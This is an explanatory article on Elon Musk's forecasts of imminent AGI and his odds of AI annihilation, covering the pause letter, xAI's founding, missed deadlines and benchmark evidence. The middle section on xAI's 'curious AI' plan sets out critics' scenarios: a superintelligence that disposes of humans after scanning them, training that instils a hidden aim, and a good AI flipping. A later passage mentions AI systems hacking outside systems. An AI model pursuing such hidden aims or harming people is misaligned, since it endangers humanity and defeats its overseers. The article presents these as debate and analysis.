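# Elon Musk's predictions of imminent AGI and his odds of AI annihilation

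## Musk's early warnings, the pause letter and the founding of xAI (2014 to 2023)

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has predicted for years that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon surpass human intelligence, and has given dates for when it will happen. Since 2024 he has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He makes these predictions while running his own AI company, xAI, which he founded in 2023 and which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026.

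Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across the full range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. OpenAI (2025), the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, set a higher bar for AGI in a court filing, describing it as systems "generally smarter than humans" that can outperform them at most economically valuable work. In July 2023, Musk said he would not call a system AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, because humans have solved many, CMSWire reported. Very few individual people have ever solved one, so Musk was comparing AI with humanity as a whole.

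### From "summoning the demon" to OpenAI

Musk's worry about AI goes back at least to 2012, when he met Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at a conference. According to Walter Isaacson's *The control key* (2023), Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. In the canteen, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats.

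In October 2014, Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," according to Kedmey (2014) in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He compared AI's inventors to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He called AI perhaps the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and asked for international regulation, but gave no date or odds.

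A year later he helped to found OpenAI, a lab intended to build AGI and compete with Google, which owned DeepMind. "I came up with the name and the concept," he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April 2023, according to the Associated Press's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023). At the time of the interview, Musk complained that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously, TechCentral reported.

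OpenAI, which Musk has since sued, disputes that the lab was his idea. It says Sam Altman, now its chief executive, proposed it to Musk in May 2015. But OpenAI's account supports Musk's claim that the lab was meant as a counterweight to Google. It says that at a dinner that July, the founders discussed whether a new project could become and stay competitive with Google's DeepMind.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk as co-chair of the board and a pledge from him of $1 billion. He left the board in February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he had asked for majority ownership and initial control of a planned for-profit arm, then proposed merging the lab into Tesla, and had written that it was otherwise on "a path of certain failure relative to Google." Musk's explanation, quoted by Associated Press, was that Tesla was competing for some of the same people and that he disagreed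 with some of what the OpenAI team wanted to do. OpenAI's account of his motives deserves some caution because it is a party to the dispute, but the emails it quotes are his. In them, five years before xAI, he argued that the way to keep up with Google was through a company he controlled.

### Two early dates: 2020 and 2022

In July 2020 Musk told Maureen Dowd of *The New York Times*, in an interview that also ran in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk*, that "we're headed toward a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans" and that he thought the time frame was "less than five years from now." He added that this did not mean everything would go to hell in five years, only that "things get unstable or weird." He based the forecast on his experience of working with AI at Tesla. He explained the doubters by saying that very smart people cannot believe a computer will ever be as smart as they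 are. Even if he was right, that would explain why people neglect the subject, but it would not support a forecast of five years over one of fifteen.

Cuthbertson (2020), in *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*, turned the remark into a forecast that AI could overtake humans by 2025, and contrasted it with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of around 2045. "Overtake" is weaker than Musk's wording, since it would cover a machine only slightly better than people, while "vastly smarter than humans" comes close to describing superintelligence. The five years ended in July 2025 without any such system.

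Musk's next date was later, and for a lesser achievement. At the end of May 2022 he told Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, in a public post that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, answered within the week. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, had offered Musk a $100,000 bet; Vivek Wadhwa, who writes on technology, matched it, and other backers raised the pool to half a million. To win, Musk would need AI to pass at least three of five tests:

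- watch a film and explain its characters, their conflicts and their motives;
- do the same for novels, going beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn mathematical proofs written in prose into a form that a computer can verify.

Marcus and Wadhwa complained that Musk had a record of bold predictions that failed, citing Tesla's promised self-driving taxis, and that talk of imminent AGI might serve Tesla by drawing attention away from the faults of its driving software. The second complaint is a guess about motive. Their bet is more useful than either complaint because it provided a way to tell whether AGI had arrived, which the post lacked. Musk had not responded when Wadhwa and Marcus published.

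### The pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In a letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt."

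The proposed pause was narrower than much of the discussion suggested. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want a ban on AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market. The pause would have applied only to labs preparing to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, and few such labs existed in the spring of 2023.

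Musk signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Bengio's institute, Mila, confirmed his signature of 29 March in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but no leading lab announced the pause and no government imposed the moratorium. By July Musk was saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that it did not seem realistic. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a larger demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed the later statement.

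### Did Musk want time to catch up?

Musk had set up a competitor, X.AI Corp., thirteen days before the date on the letter. Nevada's Business Portal's *Filing History* (2023) gives the company's formation date as 9 March 2023. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running report on the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, says he signed the letter shortly before he incorporated the company, but the state record shows that the company came first. Musk announced a planned chatbot on Carlson's programme in April and launched xAI publicly in July, both within the six months for which he had asked others to pause.

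The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to 'take down' AI rival* summarizes OpenAI's April 2025 countersuit as alleging that Musk "quietly created" xAI and backed the moratorium days later. The allegation implies that he wanted the leading AI developers to pause while he caught up.

The terms of the letter give the charge some support. xAI was two weeks old and could not have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause on training such models would have held OpenAI back considerably without affecting xAI. Musk also knew he was behind; he told Carlson that he was "starting late." On the other hand, he had been calling for regulation since 2014, before he had any AI lab to favour, and people with no competing company signed the same letter. Six months is also not long to assemble a team and the computing power to match GPT-4. The chronology is consistent with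 Musk both fearing AI and wanting to win at it.

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed the new company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" which hundreds of other people had signed. That may explain why he saw no duty to disclose, but it doesn't explain why he signed, and it plays down a document that had asked governments to step in if the labs would not. The American Lawyer (2026) reported that jurors found Musk had brought his claims too late, so the verdict doesn't establish his motive either.

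He had explained himself more fully in July 2023, in a talk on Twitter's audio service. He said he had been reluctant to enter the field because the power of a digital superintelligence worried him. But he called AGI "inevitable" and said that spectators do not get to decide the outcome, according to Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. He also did not want a single company to monopolize AI. These are coherent reasons for joining a race he had failed to stop, but they are hard to reconcile with the letter's statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

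### A curious AI as a safe AI

The company's website put its goal in one line: "to understand the true nature of the universe," as Dezeen quoted it. Musk presented this as a safety plan as well as a research programme. He had first made the case to Carlson in April, when the project was still "TruthGPT". An AI that cares about understanding the universe, he said in remarks that appear in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, "is unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe." Set out in steps, the argument runs:

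1. An AI whose main concern is to understand the universe will preserve what is interesting in it.
2. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
3. xAI can build an AI that has this concern and keeps it after becoming superintelligent.
4. Therefore a superintelligence from xAI would be unlikely to annihilate humanity.

Musk supported the first premise by analogy, saying that humans respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them (The Decoder, 2023). For the second, he said that the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system, even taken together, were less interesting than humanity. He did not state the third premise, although the whole argument depends on it.

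The blogger Scott Alexander raised the main objection within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He argued that being curious about a creature doesn't imply concern for its welfare or freedom. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, for example, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious superintelligence might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also lose interest in humans once it had learned what it wanted to know. Alexander thought it would most likely scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run its experiments on simulations.

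Some of these outcomes, such as life in a tank, are consistent with Musk's conclusion, because he promised only that humans would probably survive. Only the scanning scenario challenges his argument itself, because it shows how an AI could find humans interesting without keeping them alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient use of resources for an AI that wants truths. Musk's chimpanzee example hardly helps his case, because although humans have not exterminated chimpanzees, they have caged them, experimented on them and cleared much of their forest.

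The third premise also has problems. Developers shape an AI's behaviour by rewarding some actions and punishing others, and Alexander pointed out that many different aims can produce the same rewarded actions. Suppose xAI rewards whatever looks curious, and the AI explores the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune. It may have learned curiosity as people understand it, or it may have learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, and an empty solar system would satisfy that aim. Training would not distinguish between the two. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI, and cite the later misbehaviour of Grok, xAI's chatbot, as an example.

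Musk seems never to have answered the fruit fly objection directly. The closest he came was to argue against the alternative, programming morality into an AI. He asked whose morality it should be, and he feared that an AI trained to be good could flip into its opposite, a hypothesis known as the Waluigi effect after the villainous double of a Nintendo character. Alexander sympathized with the first worry but saw little evidence for the second. He added that if such flips do happen, a curious AI could also flip, into one that prefers dull moon rocks to people. Alexander himself preferred an AI that follows orders, because its owner could still tell it to stop. Musk made only a modest claim for a curious AI, calling it "the best thing I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint".

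### The estimates of 2023

Musk's public remarks about the danger that year were milder than his later figure. In September 2023, after a meeting on AI with US officials, he told reporters, "There's some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all," but added that he thought the chance was low (Rella, 2024, *Elon Musk Says AI Technology Will Be Smarter Than 'Any Human'*). In November he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the probability of AI going bad was "not 0%" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). He also told Sunak that there would for the first time be "something that is smarter than the smartest human", but did not say when. He said AI was growing in capability by "perhaps five or tenfold per year", without explaining what he was counting.

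In another forecast from 2023, as Rella recalled it, Musk expected superintelligence in five to six years, which means 2028 or 2029. That was three or four years later than the date he gave in the 2020 interview. It was still a faster timeline than in the 2022 post, in which he had expected AGI, rather than superintelligence, by about that time. In April 2024, five months after the conversation with Sunak, he said that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

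## The forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

In March 2024 Musk made two forecasts on X in reply to a clip of the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicting that AI would match any person by 2029. Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be "smarter than all humans combined," according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*.

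He repeated both on 8 April, in a live conversation on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year." A few minutes later Tangen asked when he expected proper AGI, and Musk said it depended on the definition. HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* quoted him as saying that if AGI meant "smarter than the smartest human", it was "probably next year, within two years." The post and the first answer set a deadline of the end of 2025, while the second answer, counted from the day he spoke, extends it to April 2026.

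Musk's forecast about all humans changed too. According to the transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk TROLLS Interviewer!!!* (2024), he first told Tangen that in five years the total "sentient compute" in AI would probably exceed that of all humans, which sounds like a claim about the amount of hardware. He then said that AI was probably five years from being smarter than all humans working together with the help of computers. That is a harder test than the one in his post, since the humans could presumably use AI as well. All these versions set the date at 2029.

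The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024) reported the single-human forecast as conditional on supplies of electricity and hardware keeping up. The transcript doesn't quite support this. Musk gave the date first, and mentioned shortages only when Tangen asked what the AI race depended on. He said chips had been scarce in 2023, voltage transformers were becoming scarce in 2024, and electricity would be the limit within one to three years. So he knew about the bottlenecks and still gave the date. A shortage of chips didn't stop his own company, either. He told Tangen that Grok 3, a coming version of xAI's model, would need 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI had that many running in Memphis before the end of 2024, and it released Grok 3 in February 2025.

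### The argument from computing power

Musk based the forecast mainly on the growth of hardware. He said the computers coming online for AI were increasing at least tenfold every year, "if not every 6 to nine months," and settled on tenfold every nine months as a working figure. He also cited "many, many software breakthroughs" and concluded that the resulting curve "looks insane."

The curve was steep, but much less steep than he said. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It puts growth in the computing power used to train the most advanced models at four- to fivefold a year. Over the 21 months between the interview and the end of 2025, the difference compounds:

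| Rate | Growth per year | Growth over 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, tenfold every six months | 100-fold | about 3,200-fold |
| Musk, tenfold every nine months | 22-fold | about 215-fold |
| Musk, tenfold every year | 10-fold | about 56-fold |
| Epoch AI, computing power used in training | 4- to 5-fold | about 11- to 17-fold |
| Epoch AI, total capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold | about 8-fold |

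Musk may have meant the new hardware added each year rather than the total stock. That would not make his figure correct, because when a stock grows at a steady exponential rate, the yearly additions grow at the same rate.

Even with a correct growth rate, Musk could not have calculated a date without knowing how much more capable AI becomes with each tenfold increase in computing power and how far it still had to go to match the smartest human. Researchers can partly answer the first question. As developers add computing power and data, a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly regular curve. But nobody knows what level of error corresponds to the smartest human, or whether any level does. Musk suggested comparing the total computing power of machines with that of human brains, which at least sets a definite threshold. But this comparison assumes that equal computing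 power means equal intelligence, and if that were true, the software breakthroughs in his own argument would be unnecessary.

He also described a shortage of training data, which more chips cannot solve. He told Tangen that all the books ever written provide only a small amount, and that developers were starting to run out even of video and podcasts. He thought they could get around this with synthetic data, which AI generates, and with video of the real world, which Tesla's cars record in large quantities. He may have been right, but it was also unclear how quickly either would work, and he didn't adjust the date to account for that.

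In later remarks, Musk no longer mentioned hardware and said that AI itself was "getting 10 times better each year." Gary Marcus, the scientist who had offered him a bet in 2022, objected in Mind Matters that Musk had named no measure by which this was true.

### Missed dates for driverless cars

Few experts agreed with Musk, even among optimists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently said that AGI could arrive by 2030. In PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*, Yigit Ihlamur, an AI researcher who runs an AI investment firm, said that "Elon is right." But he added that AI would be smarter than people in more areas, "but not all areas," which is hard to reconcile with being smarter than the smartest human. Flavio Villanustre, a security executive at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told PYMNTS that such an AI was highly unlikely within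 a decade. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the same week that human-level AI was still far off, according to Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024).

Several critics pointed to Musk's record instead of the technology. Grady Booch, a software engineer, told Ars Technica that Musk had "a profoundly bad record at predicting anything associated with AI," citing his 2016 promise of fully self-driving cars. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) observed that his forecasts tend to be premature when they concern something he is selling. At the time, xAI was trying to raise billions of dollars at an $18 billion valuation, which gave him a motive to exaggerate. That motive doesn't show that his forecast was false, and his record on self-driving cars is better evidence against it.

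Musk has a long record of missed forecasts about self-driving cars. In 2015 he said autonomous cars would be available within three years, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025). In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he said there would be a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Hudson Labs (2026), a financial research company, has scored his public forecasts about Tesla against their deadlines. It lists ten forecasts from between February 2019 and January 2021 about cars driving without human supervision, and all ten failed. Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides began in Austin in June 2025, with about ten vehicles and a safety monitor in the front seat of each.

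Musk does not deny this. In 2023 he called himself the "boy who cried FSD", after Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for the software. He says that he delivers in the end, and this has some support, since by late 2026 Tesla was carrying passengers without a supervisor in parts of Texas and Florida. Hudson Labs also credits him with some accurate forecasts, including that the Shanghai factory would be producing cars in volume by the end of 2019 and that deliveries would grow by more than half in 2021. Those were targets for building and selling more of something Tesla already knew how to make. Driverless cars depended on solving an open problem in AI, and his dates for them were years too early. The forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human depended on a much larger open problem of the same kind.

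### The million-dollar bet

The day after the Tangen interview, Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. Damion Hankejh, an investor, soon offered to raise the stake to $10 million, and Marcus relayed the offer to Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

These terms heavily favoured the sceptics. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. On that reading, Marcus and Hankejh needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. Marcus's many candidates included ordinary tasks, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film, mastering the basics of a new video game within hours, and writing a biography without making things up. Others were rare even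 among humans, such as making a Nobel-calibre discovery or writing a Pulitzer-calibre book. A few, such as babysitting and riding a mountain bike through a forest, went beyond his own reading because they are not intellectual work in the usual sense, but he didn't need them.

Musk never answered, and *The Wall Street Journal* got no reply when it asked his representatives about the bet. Marcus admitted that he would not have taken it either in Musk's place. Refusing such terms is sensible for anyone who means "smarter" more loosely than Marcus did, but Musk didn't offer other terms, so there was no agreed test when the deadline came.

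### Where AI stood at the deadline

Three measurements from late 2025 can serve as an indirect test of the forecast. They describe AI at the deadline, and newer models have since surpassed some of these results.

The first concerns paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork. The projects covered 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each came with the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The typical project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken more than 100 hours. AI agents received the same brief and files. Three human evaluators per project then judged, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as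 at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 2.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 1.7%. Grok 4 earned $858 out of a possible $143,991, based on what the clients had paid. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt or empty files, or videos that ran eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, reports and simple data graphics. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged other research in which models came close to human professionals on narrower tasks such as writing and web search.

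A single person would have failed most of these projects too, since few architects can also mix audio and build video games. The index compares AI with a workforce of specialists, so it shows that AI was not better than the best human in each field, but it doesn't show whether AI was better than one person overall.

The second measurement comes closer to that comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. A score of 100% would mean AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full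 marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories, such as what was said in a conversation the day before.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticized the equal weights and asked whether a system that cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. If it should not, GPT-5's score is too high. Someone more sympathetic to Musk might say that memory is not what people mean by "smart" and leave it out. GPT-5 would then score 57 out of 90, or 63%. Either way, it falls well short of a well-educated adult, which is a much lower bar than the smartest human.

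METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, and *h* is the model's time horizon. The longest horizon METR had published by the end of 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. For an 80% chance of success, the length fell to 27 minutes. An outstanding programmer would not be expected to fail half the tasks that a competent colleague finishes in an afternoon.

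AI had come much closer in mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Almost no adult could do that, but five of the teenage contestants had perfect scores.

### Whether any reading of "smarter" saves the forecast

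If "smarter than any one human" means better than the best person at every kind of mental work, the forecast failed by a wide margin. It also failed if the phrase means more capable than any given person across the whole range of human abilities, because GPT-5 had gaps that ordinary adults do not. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that an AI smarter than an individual human would have to be better at "completely new problems". GPT-5 scored seven out of ten on the reasoning tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, but zero on working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is close to Kording's standard.

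The forecast is true only if "smarter" is read so loosely that AI already qualified when Musk made the prediction. By the end of 2025, AI could recall more facts than any person and write a passable report in seconds, but both were already true in April 2024. Villanustre remarked that month that AI was better than almost everyone at remembering what it had learned and applying it to new situations. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point to Axios using the example of a pocket calculator, which is far "smarter" than people at arithmetic.

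Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, objected to the comparison, telling Ars Technica that intelligence "is not a single value." She still expected powerful men with investments in AI to announce by the end of 2025 that AI was smarter than humans. If her objection is right, the forecast had no clear meaning, so it could not come true or fail. But Musk invited the comparison when he accepted "smarter than the smartest human" as a definition, and AI in late 2025 did not meet that definition on any of the measures above.

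Musk said "probably", so one miss would not show that his judgement was poor. But he had also missed his dates for driverless cars for a decade, so bad luck is not the most likely explanation. In the last days of December 2025, Theo Wayt of The Information listed AI models, robots and robotaxis among the promises on which Musk's companies had fallen short that year.

The looser wording, "within two years", extended the deadline by only three months, to April 2026. That September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the forecast had not come true and that machines still struggled with things smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. Marcus had publicly offered to bet against Musk and is not a neutral judge, but measurements from late 2025 support him on this point, and the gaps they showed were too wide to close by April.

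## The new dates given in 2026 and how the forecasts stand now

Musk was naming new dates before his old one had passed. In 2024 he had forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. In September 2025, with three and a half months left, he wrote on X that xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5, its next major model, and added, "Never thought that before." IBTimes UK's *The Holy Grail of AI?* quotes the post. If he still held to his 2024 forecast, he must have expected a rival to reach that level first.

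On 18 October Musk put the probability of Grok 5 achieving AGI at "10% and rising", according to Teslamagz. He also wrote that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. In December he said xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026, and the following March he said Tesla would be "one of the companies" to reach it first, according to Molla in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*.

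Musk gave fuller forecasts at Davos on 22 January 2026, in conversation with Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that, at the rate AI was progressing, we "might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, and that he would say "no later than next year". A few minutes earlier he had called electricity the limiting factor and said that the industry would be making more chips than it could turn on, perhaps before the end of the year. He had also named a bottleneck when he gave a date in 2024.

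On 31 August Musk wrote on X that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", meaning any task that does not involve shaping physical matter. In September he replied to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had reposted his own 2021 forecast that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called that too conservative and said AI would surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to Jin (2026) in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*.

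| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Months after the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | 0 |
| September 2025 | xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5 | None given | – |
| October 2025 | 10% chance that Grok 5 achieves AGI | None given | – |
| December 2025 | xAI could reach AGI | 2026 at the earliest | – |
| January 2026 | AI "might" be smarter than any human | End of 2026 | 12 |
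| January 2026 | The same, "no later than next year" | End of 2027 | 24 |
| March 2026 | Tesla among the first companies to reach AGI | None given | – |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | 24 |
| September 2026 | AI better than humans in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 24 to 36 |

### How far the dates have moved

Musk's predicted date for AGI moved 24 months later in the 29 months between April 2024 and August 2026, or about ten months for every twelve that passed. His outer limit moved even more steadily, staying about two years away. In April 2024 he said "within two years", and at Davos he said "no later than next year", which left 23 months.

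Musk's August 2026 forecast, however, went further than his 2024 one and allowed 16 months instead of 21. In 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any one human, and no one person can animate a film, audit a bank and write an operating system. The AI he predicted in 2026 would be superhuman at anything digital, so it would have to beat the best specialist at each of those jobs. It would also have to do so at all the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index.

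He has also moved the all-humans forecast. Fortune reported one version, which he gave on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who writes about technological abundance. He gave another in his July 2026 interview with The Economist, which *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) partly transcribes.

| Date | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | AI "smarter than all humans combined" | 2029 |
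| Early January 2026 | AI surpasses "the intelligence of all humans combined" | 2030 |
| 22 January 2026 | AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively" | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | AI may exceed "the sum of human intelligence" | About mid-2031 |

In April 2024 Musk predicted the event was five years away, and in July 2026 he predicted it was "roughly five years" away. His predicted date had moved back by about 27 months, as much time as had passed. A forecaster who learned nothing new in that time would have kept the original date. Musk moved it back even though he thought AI was advancing faster than any technology he had seen. He may be using "five years" to mean "soon" rather than as an estimate.

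### Marcus's critique

Two days after the August post, Marcus compared it with the April 2024 forecast and wrote that all Musk had done was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027." He predicted more such forecasts, "with more dates silently shifted back." He had offered Musk a million-dollar bet on this forecast as well, and again got no answer.

Marcus blamed the press for letting this go on. He argued that reporters mostly repeat a chief executive's predictions without questioning them, as they had done for a decade with Musk's driverless cars. His example was an article that morning in The Information about Musk's plans for a billion humanoid robots. Marcus had asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about the robots, and Brooks called the forecast a "hallucination", since no humanoid robot now at work comes anywhere near 1% of a person's productivity. Marcus complained that The Information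 had neither checked Musk's record nor questioned his motive. The motive seemed plain to Marcus because the forecasts miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction." He made the same complaint about coverage of Sam Altman.

Marcus is right that Musk moved the dates without explanation. At Davos, three weeks after the 2025 deadline passed, Musk gave a new date and didn't mention the old one. The forecast itself may also have changed, depending on how one reads the original. In 2024 Marcus took it to cover any intellectual work that any human can do, and on that reading the August version adds little. If the original claimed less than that, Musk strengthened his forecast as well as postponing it.

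Some of the coverage overstated Musk's claims. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026) reported him as saying at Davos that AI was already smarter than any individual human, but he had said it might be by the end of the year. The Independent's *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI* left his odds out of the headline, though Musk had encouraged this by saying "will be" himself. Other reporters, however, checked his claims. Molla pointed out in March that Musk's two years were about to run out, and at the end of 2025 The Information itself had listed promises his companies had broken.

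"Invariably" is too strong a word for the share-price charge. On 10 November Musk said that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, International Business Times UK, 2026). He would not have volunteered this if he spoke only to lift his stock, though he softened it by predicting that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. He also profits when Anthropic does well, since it has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month (*Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, IBTimes UK, 2026). Excitement about AI in general is therefore good for his business even when another lab is ahead.

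Musk's optimism may explain his forecasts as much as money does. He ended the Davos interview by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right." Anyone who forecasts by that rule will give dates that are too early, though it may be sensible advice for living.

In July The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* judged his predictions "worth taking seriously". The magazine's reason was Musk's influence, since he is doing more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future and 240 million people follow him on X. This doesn't rebut Marcus, because someone could accept it and still think Musk's dates worthless. Marcus named the magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, as one of the few journalists who had challenged Musk.

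### "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived"

On 22 November 2026 Musk went from predicting superintelligence to announcing it. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," he wrote on X. "Welcome to the Singularity." Investment Watch Blog reproduced the post. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and begins to improve itself.

Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former poker champion, according to a report from The Ticker that srmanuel reposted on a forum (*Welcome to the Singularity*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, probably prompted his declaration. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it two days earlier. Walla's *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן* linked Musk's declaration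 to the proof.

Musk had already made a similar announcement in January, when AI agents began talking to one another on a social network called Moltbook. He wrote that these were "just the very early stages of the singularity", Fortune (2026) reported. By the summer he and Altman were both suggesting that the singularity had come. Musk cited as evidence that AI systems had hacked outside systems and solved open problems in mathematics, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Other AI leaders agreed, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described. Musk has also written "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, which suggests that he uses the term loosely.

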